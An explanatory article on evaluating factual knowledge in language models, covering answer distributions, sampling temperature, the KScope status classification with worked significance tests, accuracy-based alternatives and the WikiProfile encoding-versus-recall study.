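# Explaining when language models answer correctly: what the model knows, what the prompt contains, and how far context can steer the answer

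## What does an accuracy score leave out?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts well what comes next in a very large collection of documents. In the process, the weights come to hold a good deal of factual information. To find out how much, researchers usually ask the model a list of questions and report its accuracy, the share of its replies that match an answer key. Accuracy is easy to compute and allows quick comparisons between models, but it counts each reply only as right or wrong. It doesn't show why a reply was wrong or what would correct it.

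*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the example question "Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" The answer is Oasis. Five models could all reply "Blur", and so score zero, for different reasons. The first never learned the fact in training and is guessing, so it may well reply "the Stone Roses" on the next attempt. The second stored the fact and can answer when asked where Oasis first played, but fails when asked which band first played at the Boardwalk. The third was trained on documents that disagree, and might reply "Oasis" and "Blur" about equally often. The fourth replies "Blur" on every attempt, however the question is worded. The fifth answers correctly when given only the question, but replies "Blur" when its prompt includes a fan page that gets the story wrong.

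### Five errors, several remedies

A model that lacks a fact needs an outside source or should decline to answer, while one that has the fact but fails to produce it may only need a better prompt. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, tested whether this difference matters in practice, using three open models of that year with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They put each question to a model six times. If the right answer never appeared, they counted the fact as missing. If it appeared every time, they counted the fact as known, then looked for altered prompts that made the model get the question wrong. They then added an instruction to be factual and precise regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known facts, depending on the model and the setup, but only about 1% to 3% of the errors on missing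 ones. Some of that gap comes from the design, since the altered prompts had caused the errors on known facts.

Calderon and colleagues similarly distinguish encoding (having a fact stored in the weights) from recall (producing it when asked). They too match each failure with its own remedy, proposing broader training data or a larger model for encoding failures and better use of what the model already stores for recall failures. Some gaps in storage are hard to avoid. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, leave a model nothing to generalise from. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a model that has had only its first stage of training to invent at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives.

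*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes competing answers mainly to conflicting information in the training data. When a model has competing answers, a good passage in the prompt may be enough to make it choose the correct one. A false answer that the model gives consistently is probably harder to correct and may require a different kind of passage, as Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) suggest in *KScope*, which presents a method for classifying how well a model knows the answer to a question.

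Removing misleading text from a prompt can restore a model's correct answers. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) tested this in *Knowledge After Collapse*. They picked questions that a model answered correctly in two wordings, then pressed a false answer on it for up to four turns, stopping as soon as it adopted that answer. They then asked again with different versions of the conversation in the prompt. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from 2024, answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases with the whole conversation in place and in 42 of 46 with only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement left, so it had not lost the facts. The result does not generalise well. For the Qwen and DeepSeek models in the same comparison, the difference could not be distinguished from chance. Across six larger models accessed through online services, removing the misleading turns brought no general benefit,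 because most replies were correct again even with those turns still in the prompt.

Accuracy also lumps together replies that differ in potential harm. When Dutta and colleagues asked again with the full conversation in place, 58 of 126 replies were not correct. Only 20 of these endorsed the false answer, while 36 abstained or hedged and two gave some other answer. A user would much rather see a hedge than a confident falsehood, but right-or-wrong scoring gives both zero. Kalai and colleagues point out that, under such scoring, a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains.

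### What the weights hold and what the prompt supplies

A model's answer can draw on parametric knowledge and context. Parametric knowledge is what the model can answer from its trained weights alone. Context is any text in the prompt other than the question, such as a retrieved passage, an instruction or earlier turns of a conversation.

A model's weights don't change after training, so what it learned can become outdated. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give the example of the men's football world champions, who were Argentina from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that final can only name the new champions correctly if the prompt includes the result. Retrieval-augmented generation automates this step by searching for relevant passages and adding them to the prompt before the model answers. However, Augenstein (2026) notes in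 *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that models often ignore such passages when they conflict with what the models learned in training.

This clash, in which the context contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, is called a context-memory conflict. Fouilhé and colleagues study it with simple prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital of Poland. We would want the model to answer Warsaw here, but to follow the prompt in the football final example. The form of the prompts does not distinguish the two cases, so a high rate of following the context is neither good nor bad in itself. Contradictions can also arise between two passages in the same prompt, or within the model's weights, as with the model that is split between Oasis and Blur.

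One has to measure what a model answers unaided before interpreting how a passage affects its answers. In the experiments of Fouilhé and colleagues, small older models hardly ever gave the true author of a book once the prompt had named a false one. But GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name any of those authors without context either, so their errors don't show that they favor context over what they know.

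Steering by context means changing a model's answer by changing the text of its prompt. It differs from activation steering, which *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes as modifying the model's internal representations directly. It also differs from the weight edits that *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) discusses, which alter the model permanently.

### From one reply to an answer distribution

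A model does not compute a single reply. At each step it assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one), converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. This drawing is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how much the likeliest tokens dominate. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives the usual rule, in which the probability of token $v$ depends on its score $z_v$ and the temperature $T$:

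$$P(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{u}\exp(z_u/T)}$$

An accuracy score partly reflects the sampling temperature, a setting that doesn't change the model's weights or what it learned. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that at temperature 1 the model uses its learned distribution unchanged. Lower temperatures sharpen the distribution, and higher ones flatten it. For example, if three one-token answers have probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely token. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) compared thirteen models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points of accuracy and the other seven lost at most 10.

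The answer distribution is the set of probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers to a question. Researchers often estimate it by asking the same question many times and counting how often each answer appears. For replies longer than one token, there is rarely a better way, because a huge number of different replies can end in the same answer.

A single reply is one draw from this distribution, so it can make a model look more or less knowledgeable than it is. Suppose the correct answer is Oasis, and one model gives Oasis a probability of 0.45, Blur 0.45 and a third band 0.10, while another gives Oasis 0.60 and two rivals 0.20 each. Asked once, the second model still gets the question wrong 40% of the time, and there is an 18% chance that it fails while the first succeeds, so that accuracy ranks the two in the wrong order. A single reply can also make a confident guess look like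 a false belief. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn, so all three dates were wrong, and the differences between them suggest that the model was guessing.

At temperature 0, a model always gives its most probable answer, so an answer barely more probable than the next one comes out as consistently as one with a probability of 0.99. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. When Fouilhé and colleagues changed only the phrasing of the question to Qwen3-14B, from a plain question-and-answer format to a sentence beginning "Of course", the share of memorised answers it gave when the context contradicted them changed by as much as 95 percentage points. (In their abstract, they give 80 points as the largest effect of phrasing.) A distribution estimated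 from one wording may therefore reflect that wording as much as the model.

### Why one uncertainty number is not enough

It is tempting to summarise the whole distribution in one figure. The usual choice is entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. It is 0 when one answer has all the probability. With three possible answers, it is highest, at about 1.58 bits, when all three are equally likely.

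Xiao and colleagues use the two distributions from the Oasis example to show what entropy leaves out. The entropy of [0.45, 0.45, 0.10] is 1.369 bits, and that of [0.60, 0.20, 0.20] is 1.371 bits. In the first distribution, two answers are tied and the third is well behind, so a passage that rules out Blur would settle the tie. In the second, the model already clearly prefers Oasis, so taking its most frequent answer over several attempts would be enough. Nobody could choose between these remedies from the entropy alone.

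Entropy also doesn't measure correctness. A model that always replies Blur and one that always replies Oasis both have an entropy of 0, whichever answer is right. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) reports that when 2024 models wrongly answered questions they could otherwise answer correctly, 9% to 43% of the errors were made with high certainty, depending on the setup. Methods for reducing errors that did well on average did disproportionately badly on these high-certainty errors. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) reports something similar for prompts that leave out a definition the question depends on. The models gave stable wrong answers, and the confidence signals tested gave little warning.

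So one has to look at the shape of the distribution. When it is estimated from a limited number of replies, the counts may differ even if the underlying probabilities are equal. A significance test is a way to judge whether a difference is too large to put down to chance. It starts from a null hypothesis, for instance that Oasis and Blur are equally likely, and computes the p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. If ten replies split 6 to 4, the p-value is about 0.75, so a tie remains plausible. A split of 60 to 40 in a hundred replies gives 0.057, just above the threshold, while 61 to 39 gives 0.035 and counts as a real preference. A high p-value does not prove a tie, because there may be too few replies to reveal a difference.

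### When there is no answer to score

All of this assumes that the model gave an answer. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, checked how often it did. They collected 2,550 outputs from three Qwen and two DeepSeek models on 150 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and 150 multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge, with the models' extended reasoning mode switched off. Before scoring the outputs, they recorded how each one ended.

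With a limit of 2,048 tokens per output, 49 of the 450 Qwen outputs on MATH reached the limit before stating an answer. So did 5 of the 300 DeepSeek outputs, and none of the 750 on science questions. The 49 Qwen outputs made up most of the 77 that an automatic scorer marked as not correct. Of the other 28, three ended normally but contained no answer that the parser could read, one reached the limit after stating its answer, and 24 were finished answers that scored wrong. Roughly two thirds of the apparent errors therefore gave no evidence of what the models knew.

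Yang and Hou then gave the DeepSeek models 8,192 tokens for the same problems. The five outputs that had been cut off now finished, three with correct answers and two with wrong ones. All five changes were in the same direction, but if each direction were equally likely, a result this one-sided would occur by chance with a probability of 2 in 32, or 0.0625, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The sensible reading is that five cases are too few for the test, not that a longer limit fails to help unfinished outputs.

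Even finished answers can be marked incorrectly. Three other language models re-examined 164 MATH answers that the automatic scorer had rejected, and all three agreed that 118 of them were correct. Correcting these marks moved DeepSeek from 7.9 points behind Qwen to 6.9 points ahead at the 2,048-token limit. The new ranking is no more trustworthy than the old one, because the three models re-examined 70 DeepSeek answers at that limit and only 24 from Qwen, which gave DeepSeek many more chances to gain.

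## How can you tell what a model knows about a question?

For each question, KScope assigns a model one of five classes, which Xiao and colleagues call the model's knowledge status. It collects a hundred answers, sets aside refusals and other invalid replies, and compares the rest. In their conference slides, Xiao and colleagues use the question "Who received the first Nobel Prize in physics?" with three possible answers: Wilhelm Röntgen, who received it in 1901, Marie Curie and Albert Einstein. A model may well answer Röntgen on some attempts and Curie on others, which makes it difficult to tell whether it really prefers one of them or the difference is due to chance in sampling.

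### The five statuses

Let $x$ be the question, $y^*$ its correct answer and $\mathcal{Y} = \{y_1, \dots, y_d\}$ the set of possible answers, called the support set. The model's answer distribution gives each option $y_i$ a probability $p_i$. The knowledge modes are the options in the top group of that distribution. All of them have the same probability, and each is likelier than any option outside the group. Xiao and colleagues write the set of modes as $\mathcal{Y}_p$ and require that

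$$p_i = p_j \ \text{ for all } y_i, y_j \in \mathcal{Y}_p, \qquad p_i > p_k \ \text{ for all } y_i \in \mathcal{Y}_p,\ y_k \notin \mathcal{Y}_p$$

The status then depends on how many modes there are and whether the correct answer is one of them.

| Knowledge status | Number of modes | Is the correct answer a mode? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent correct | One | Yes | Röntgen |
| Conflicting correct | More than one, but not all | Yes | Röntgen and Curie |
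| Absent | All options | Yes, necessarily | Röntgen, Curie and Einstein |
| Conflicting wrong | More than one, but not all | No | Curie and Einstein |
| Consistent wrong | One | No | Curie |

The same definitions apply when the prompt includes a passage. The model then has a second answer distribution and a second status, and comparing them with the first pair shows what the passage changed.

Taken literally, the definition would rule out conflict for almost every question. A neural network hardly ever gives two options exactly the same probability, so nearly every question would have a single mode. In practice, a tie has to mean that two options are too close to tell apart with the answers collected, so what each status means depends partly on how the answers are collected and tested.

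### Collecting a hundred answers

KScope starts with 20 paraphrases of the question, because wording alone can change a model's answer. It then collects 100 answers at temperature 1 across these paraphrases, or five per paraphrase if they are split evenly.

The prompt instructs the model to use no external context, to explain its reasoning briefly step by step (chain-of-thought prompting), and then to give the number of its chosen option. A status therefore describes what a model answers after some reasoning, which can differ from what it would answer immediately.

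Some replies match none of the options, because the model refuses to answer or names something that isn't on the list. If $N'$ of the $N$ replies are invalid and $n_i$ replies choose option $i$, the estimated probability of that option is its share of the valid replies:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{n_i}{N - N'}$$

A multiple-choice question comes with its support set. For an open question, KScope creates one by grouping replies with the same meaning, so "Röntgen" and "It went to Wilhelm Röntgen" count as the same answer. In an open-ended test on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining several facts, Xiao and colleagues used Gemma-2-9b, a small Google model, to group the replies. Grouping mistakes can make the label wrong. For example, if the grouping model split sixty replies with the same meaning into two groups of thirty, one firm answer would look like a conflict.

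The main experiments used only three-option questions. They covered 6,212 comparisons of cancer treatments from Hemonc, 1,000 medical research questions from PubMedQA, 3,596 Google searches from Natural Questions (NQ) and 6,119 questions from HotpotQA. Xiao and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, all released in 2024, with 2 to 70 billion parameters. At 100 answers per question, classifying what these models know without context takes about 1.7 million answers per model and 15 million in total. The researchers say they stopped at three options because of the computing required.

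### Two examples, four tests

Suppose two models each give 100 replies to a question. The first answers Röntgen 46 times, Curie 42 times and Einstein 8 times. The second gives those answers 60, 20 and 16 times. The other four replies from each model are invalid. KScope applies four tests in a fixed order, all at a significance level of 0.05.

KScope first tests whether too many replies are invalid. The null hypothesis is that a reply is as likely to be invalid as valid, and a one-sided exact binomial test gives the probability of seeing at least this many invalid replies if that were so. If at least 59 of 100 replies are invalid, KScope rejects the hypothesis, labels the knowledge absent and stops (59 gives a p-value of 0.044, and 58 gives 0.067). With only four invalid replies, the p-value is practically 1, so both models proceed to the next test with 96 valid answers.

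The next test checks for uniform guessing. A model that guessed evenly among three options would, on average, give each one 32 times in 96 answers. The exact multinomial test considers all 4,753 ways to divide 96 answers among three options and adds up the probabilities, under even guessing, of those no likelier than the observed division. This total is the p-value. It is below one in a million for both models, which rules out even guessing. A p-value above 0.05 would have meant absent knowledge.

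The test for conflict compares even guessing with three other patterns, in each of which two options tie and the third lies below them. Each pattern gives the two tied options the average of their observed shares. The likelihood ratio test measures how much better such a pattern explains the counts than even guessing does:

$$\Lambda = 2\sum_i n_i \ln\frac{p_i^{\text{pattern}}}{1/3}$$

Trying three patterns gives three chances for a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the significance level by three, to about 0.0167. Each pattern has one probability that is free to vary, so $\Lambda$ must exceed about 5.73 under the usual chi-square approximation.

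For the model with counts of 46, 42 and 8, a tie between Röntgen and Curie puts each at 44 answers out of 96, or 0.458, and leaves Einstein at 0.083:

$$\Lambda = 2\left[88\ln\frac{0.458}{0.333} + 8\ln\frac{0.083}{0.333}\right] \approx 2(28.02 - 11.09) \approx 33.9$$

This is far above 5.73. The other two patterns are inconsistent because each requires the tied names to rank above the third. A tie between Röntgen and Einstein would put each at 27 answers, below Curie's 42, and a tie between Curie and Einstein would put each at 25, below Röntgen's 46. Röntgen and Curie therefore go through to the last test.

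For the model with counts of 60, 20 and 16, two patterns are possible. Röntgen and Curie average 40, which is above Einstein's 16, and Röntgen and Einstein average 38, which is above Curie's 20:

$$\Lambda_{\text{Röntgen, Curie}} = 2\left[80\ln\frac{40}{32} + 16\ln\frac{16}{32}\right] \approx 13.5$$

$$\Lambda_{\text{Röntgen, Einstein}} = 2\left[76\ln\frac{38}{32} + 20\ln\frac{20}{32}\right] \approx 7.3$$

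Both values exceed 5.73, so KScope chooses between the patterns with the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises extra free parameters:

$$\text{BIC} = k\ln n - 2\ln L$$

Here $k$ is the number of probabilities free to vary, $n$ the number of answers and $L$ the likelihood of the counts under the pattern. We choose the pattern with the lowest BIC. With three options, every pattern has $k = 1$, so the penalty is always the same and only the fit affects the choice. The pattern with Röntgen and Curie fits better, and its BIC is lower by 6.2.

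The procedure selects a tied pair even for a model that answers Röntgen three times as often as Curie, because at this point it has only removed the weakest option. The final test, for consistency, compares the two remaining options under the null hypothesis that they are equally likely. For counts of 46 and 42, an exact binomial test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.37, so the two remain tied and the knowledge is conflicting. For counts of 60 and 20, the p-value is about 0.000004, so Röntgen is the only mode and the knowledge is consistent.

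The correct answer matters only at this step. It is Röntgen, so the status is conflicting correct for the first model, with 46, 42 and 8 answers, and consistent correct for the second, with 60, 20 and 16. If the correct answer had been the option with 8 answers, the first model's status would have been conflicting wrong. If it had been the option with 20 or 16, the second model's status would have been consistent wrong. The p-values would have been the same in each case.

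A consistent status doesn't imply reliable answers. The model that names Röntgen in 60 of its 100 replies has the same status as a model that names him every time.

KScope repeats the test for conflict when there are more than three options, removing one low-probability option per round. A search that ended with three of five options still tied would also count as a conflict under the definitions above.

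Without context, the nine models Xiao and colleagues tested gave consistent answers, whether correct or wrong, more often than conflicting ones. Larger models in each family had more consistent correct knowledge, and the Llama-3 family had the most, ahead of Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2. Averaged across the nine models, the share of consistent correct knowledge was lower on the two medical datasets than on the two general ones.

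### How firm are the labels?

Knowledge is classed as absent or conflicting when a test fails to find a difference, which depends partly on the number of answers. Counts of 46 and 42 are a tie. With a hundred times as many answers in the same proportions, counts of 4,600 and 4,200 would give a p-value of about 0.00001, and the status would change from conflicting to consistent even though the model was the same. At these proportions, the change would happen at about 1,500 answers.

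With 100 answers, KScope can detect only fairly large preferences. If 88 valid answers are divided between two options, the split must be at least 53 to 35 for the final test to detect a preference. A model that truly favoured one option by 55% to 45% would reach such a split only about one time in five, and would otherwise be labelled conflicting. If KScope tests each direction at the 0.05 level, it will also label a model that favours neither option as consistent about 7% of the time.

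Xiao and colleagues chose the sample size by varying the number of paraphrases and answers for Llama-3 8B on Hemonc. The share of questions changing status levelled off at 20 paraphrases and 100 answers. This is useful evidence that the labels aren't mostly noise, although it comes from one model and one dataset. It is also consistent with close calls remaining ties as the sample grows, since the tie between 46 and 42 would remain after three successive doublings. The plateau shows that a moderately larger sample would change few labels, but it doesn't show that the ties are real.

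A more awkward case arises when a model clearly favours one answer and splits the rest equally between two others. Suppose the 96 valid answers split 48, 24 and 24. The test for uniform guessing rejects that explanation, with a p-value below 0.01, and comparing 48 with 24 would also show a clear preference. But the procedure never makes that comparison, because it tests for conflict first, and that test considers only patterns with two options tied at the top. The two patterns possible here each give a $\Lambda$ of about 3.2, well short of 5.73, so the published rules classify the model's knowledge as absent, even though it gives one answer half the time, twice as often as any other. With 200 answers in the same proportions, $\Lambda$ would be 6.3 and the status would be consistent. Adding a pattern with one option above two tied ones would probably fix this.

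The absent status also groups together models that guess evenly among the options, models that usually refuse, and models that usually name an answer outside the list. Xiao and colleagues do this deliberately, because a model without enough knowledge may respond in any of these ways. But a model can also refuse out of caution when it knows the answer. The cut-off is also abrupt. A model that refuses 58 times and answers Röntgen 42 times is classed as consistent correct, but with 59 refusals and 41 answers its knowledge would be classed as absent.

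A tendency to refuse can shift the results for a whole model family. In the open-ended test on HotpotQA, Xiao and colleagues found that the Gemma models often refused when they had neither answer options nor a passage, which increased their share of absent knowledge. For Llama and Qwen, the trend was mostly the opposite. Removing the options probably didn't take knowledge away from one family and give it to the others, so a status is better understood as describing a model together with the form of the question.

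The choice of answer options also affects the results. NQ and HotpotQA are open-ended datasets, so Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4o write two wrong answers for each question, similar in type to the correct one. A model that usually answers that Max Planck won the first Nobel Prize in physics can't do so if Planck isn't listed. It might pick Röntgen, the correct answer, because the other options seem less likely, and its false belief would not be counted.

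An implausible option can also make a guess look like knowledge. One example in GPT-4o's instructions is a question about whether two people had the same nationality, with "Yes" as the correct answer and "No" and "Maybe" as the wrong ones. Hardly any model would choose "Maybe", so a model with no knowledge of the answer would split its answers between "Yes" and "No". KScope would then label its knowledge "conflicting correct" when "absent" would be more accurate.

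This affects how to interpret their finding that the correct answer was usually among the modes when models were in conflict. Two modes picked at random from three options would include the correct answer two times out of three, so the shares of conflicting correct and conflicting wrong knowledge need to be compared with that baseline before they count as evidence of partial knowledge.

Another problem is that the tests treat the 100 answers as independent, although groups of them share a paraphrase. For example, a model might always give the same answer to the same wording, Röntgen for 12 of the paraphrases and Curie for the other 8. With five answers per paraphrase, the counts are 60 and 40, and the one-sided p-value is 0.028, so the model counts as consistent. But the evidence is really 12 wordings against 8, which gives a p-value of 0.25. Most models will fall somewhere between this extreme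 and full independence. Recording which paraphrase produced each answer would show how much of a conflict comes from wording. If a model answers consistently within each wording, a clearer question may be enough to resolve the conflict.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their main experiments used only three options, and their passages always contained evidence for the correct answer, whereas a real search system may return irrelevant or contradictory text. This second limit concerns their results on context more than the classification.

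### Accuracy cut-offs as an alternative

Simpler schemes look only at how often a model is right. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted facts into four levels by asking each question with several different sets of worked examples in the prompt. A fact was highly known if the model was right every time at temperature 0, and maybe known if it was right only some of the time. It was weakly known if the model was never right at temperature 0 but sometimes right at a higher temperature, and unknown if it was never right at all. This scheme makes finer distinctions than KScope among facts that a model sometimes gets right, but it doesn't distinguish between wrong answers, so a fact counts as unknown whether the model has a firm false belief about it or just guesses badly.

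Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Know More, Know Clearer*, classify a model's knowledge as mastered, confused or missing to decide what additional training material the model needs. They sample 16 direct answers per question, without chain-of-thought reasoning, and compute the share that are correct. A share of at least 0.80 indicates mastered knowledge, one of at most 0.20 indicates missing knowledge, and anything in between indicates confused knowledge.

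The table below applies these cut-offs to sets of 100 replies, four of them invalid, and compares the results with KScope's.

| Correct answer | Two wrong answers | KScope status | Class by accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 and 16 | Consistent correct | Confused (0.60) |
| 46 | 42 and 8 | Conflicting correct | Confused (0.46) |
| 33 | 33 and 30 | Absent | Confused (0.33) |
| 8 | 46 and 42 | Conflicting wrong | Missing (0.08) |
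| 0 | 96 and 0 | Consistent wrong | Missing (0.00) |

The confused class covers a clear preference for the correct answer, a near tie and pure guessing. These overlap partly because the questions have three options, so a guess succeeds a third of the time. Chen and colleagues used open questions, where guesses rarely succeed and would mostly fall in the missing class. That class would then mix guesses with firmly held false answers, and telling the two apart matters most if firmly held false answers need a different kind of correction.

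Chen and colleagues consider more than accuracy. They give the model the correct answer, its own 16 replies and the average accuracy and uncertainty, and ask it to assign the class. They provide 0.80 and 0.20 as reference values, with a tolerance of 0.10, but ask the model to base its final decision on the pattern of answers. For example, scattered guesses suggest missing knowledge, and partial success suggests confusion. This allows for cases that a strict cut-off would get wrong, but the result depends on a language model's judgement, and two models given the same 16 replies might disagree. KScope always gives the same label for the same counts.

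Chen and colleagues' examples show how loosely the classes can fit. Qwen2.5-7B and two further-trained models all gave 17 June 2016 as the release date of Linkin Park's album *One More Light*, which came out on 19 May 2017. Chen and colleagues present this as missing knowledge and call it a typical overconfidence error, although their instructions describe missing knowledge as scattered or highly uncertain answers. Their example of confused knowledge is a question about the name of a board in the cartoon *Ed, Edd n Eddy*, to which the same three models gave three different wrong names. One might have expected the opposite labels. The examples include only one reply from each model, so the full sets of 16 may have justified the labels better. If Qwen2.5-7B gave the same wrong date in most of 100 replies, KScope would classify it as consistent wrong.

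Measuring confidence as well as correctness is another way to separate firm errors from guesses. *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Fang and Tang, 2025) uses both to define six categories, from highly confident correct answers to confidently held misconceptions. It then uses these categories to study the effects of techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, which is relevant to KScope because all of KScope's samples involve chain-of-thought reasoning.

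Confidence would be particularly useful if it could replace repeated sampling. Chen and colleagues measure uncertainty as the average negative log-probability of the tokens in a reply:

$$U = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid q, x_{<t})$$

where $q$ is the question, $x_t$ the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ the tokens before it and $T$ the number of tokens. A low value means that the model found its own reply highly probable. When they sampled 50,000 questions and grouped them into 100 bands by uncertainty, average accuracy fell roughly exponentially as uncertainty rose. They report the same pattern in Qwen, Llama and Mistral models.

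You can't infer much about one question from an average over many, though. When Chen and colleagues plotted individual questions for Qwen2.5-7B before their additional training, the mastered, confused and missing ones overlapped heavily in uncertainty. The model's calibration error, which is the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, also averaged about 60 points out of 100 across eleven sets of questions, ranging from 34 to 82. One confident reply from a model like this is weak evidence that it knows the answer, so repeated sampling is still necessary.

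Accuracy cut-offs have practical advantages over KScope's tests. Generating 16 short answers takes much less compute than generating a hundred with reasoning, and a larger sample makes the estimated accuracy more precise without turning ties into preferences. But an estimate from only 16 answers is rough. A model that is right exactly 80% of the time would score below 0.80 in about 40% of such samples. That may be good enough for deciding which questions need more training data. KScope is more informative, despite the problems with its ties, for finding out whether a model is guessing, split between two answers or settled on a false one, because that requires looking at the wrong answers as well as the right ones.

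Neither approach can show why a model fails to produce a correct answer. The labels "absent", "missing" and "unknown" all describe what a model produces, so a fact that it stored but cannot recall looks the same in the counts as one it never learned. Calderon and colleagues designed a separate test, WikiProfile, to tell those two cases apart.

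## Does a wrong answer mean the model lacks the fact?

A wrong answer often doesn't mean the model lacks the fact. WikiProfile tests each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in ten ways, some much more helpful to the model than others. A model may complete the sentence in which a fact originally appeared but still get an ordinary question about it wrong. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the fact is stored in the model's weights but the question doesn't get the model to recall it. They report that such recall failures now account for most of the errors made by the strongest models they tested, although part of that result comes from how they count.

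### Ten ways to ask about one fact

Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers very probably train on it. Starting from 10,000 article summaries, they had Gemini-2.5-Pro pick out facts, write questions and discard any question for which a Google search found more than one answer. One remaining fact is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

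Two tasks test encoding. In one, the model receives the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and continues the text. In the other, it receives the same opening followed by a question asking for the bassist's name. The passage provides context but not the name, so the model has to supply the name itself.

Four tasks test knowledge by giving the model only a question. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, one in wording close to the article's and one in everyday language. Two reverse questions, worded in the same two ways, name Paterson and ask for the band. The last four tasks are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

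Each model answers every task eight times at temperature 1, and another language model marks the replies. If $c_q$ replies to question $q$ are correct and $i_q$ are incorrect, the question's grade is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

Replies that are only partly correct, or that can't be marked, don't count. A model passes a task if its grade is above 0.5. It encodes a fact $f$ if it passes at least one of the two encoding tasks, $\mathcal{E}_f$, and knows the fact if it passes all four questions, $Q_f$:

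$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in \mathcal{E}_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

The researchers ran the four questions with and without thinking, the text a model generates for itself before it answers. Some models had been specially trained to think, and the others received a chain-of-thought prompt. The encoding tasks always ran without thinking, so a model couldn't pass them by working out the answer. The researchers used the combined results to assign each fact to one of five profiles.

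| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not considered |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

Suppose a model gets these made-up grades on the Love and Money fact:

| Task | Without thinking | With thinking |
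|---|---|---|
| Continue the article | 3 of 7 (0.43) | Not used |
| Question after the article's opening | 7 of 8 (0.88) | Not used |
| Direct question, close to the article | 6 of 8 (0.75) | 8 of 8 (1.00) |
| Direct question, everyday wording | 5 of 8 (0.63) | 7 of 8 (0.88) |
| Reverse question, close to the article | 4 of 8 (0.50) | 6 of 8 (0.75) |
| Reverse question, everyday wording | 2 of 8 (0.25) | 5 of 8 (0.63) |

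The model encodes the fact, because 0.88 is above the pass mark. Without thinking, it doesn't count as knowing the fact, because it fails both reverse questions (a grade of exactly 0.50 is not enough to pass). With thinking, it passes all four questions, so the profile is recall with thinking. One more wrong reply in the bottom right cell would have made the profile recall failure. KScope assigns a status to each question rather than each fact, so the same model could be rated "consistent correct" on the question asking for the bassist and "consistent wrong" on the one asking for the band.

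### What thirteen models stored and recalled

The thirteen models all date from 2025. The table gives the share of facts in each profile, in per cent, for five of them.

| Profile | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Gemma3-27B | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | 72.2 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 10.3 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | 10.9 | 12.2 | 19.6 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
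| Inference without encoding | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | 1.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini-3 models encode 95% to 98% of the facts. According to the paper's introduction, they fail to recall 25% to 33% of them without thinking. The table lists about 26% for Gemini-3-Pro and 34% for GPT-5. With thinking, these two models still fail on 11% to 12% of the facts despite encoding them. Recall failures therefore greatly outnumber encoding failures in both models.

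Calderon and colleagues also conclude that making a model larger improves storage more than recall. From the smallest Gemma3 model to the largest, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of the facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But a model that stores more facts also has more facts it can fail to recall. As a share of encoded facts, recall improved a good deal with size. Without thinking, the smallest Gemma3 recalled 6%, the next two sizes 24% and 37%, and the largest 47%.

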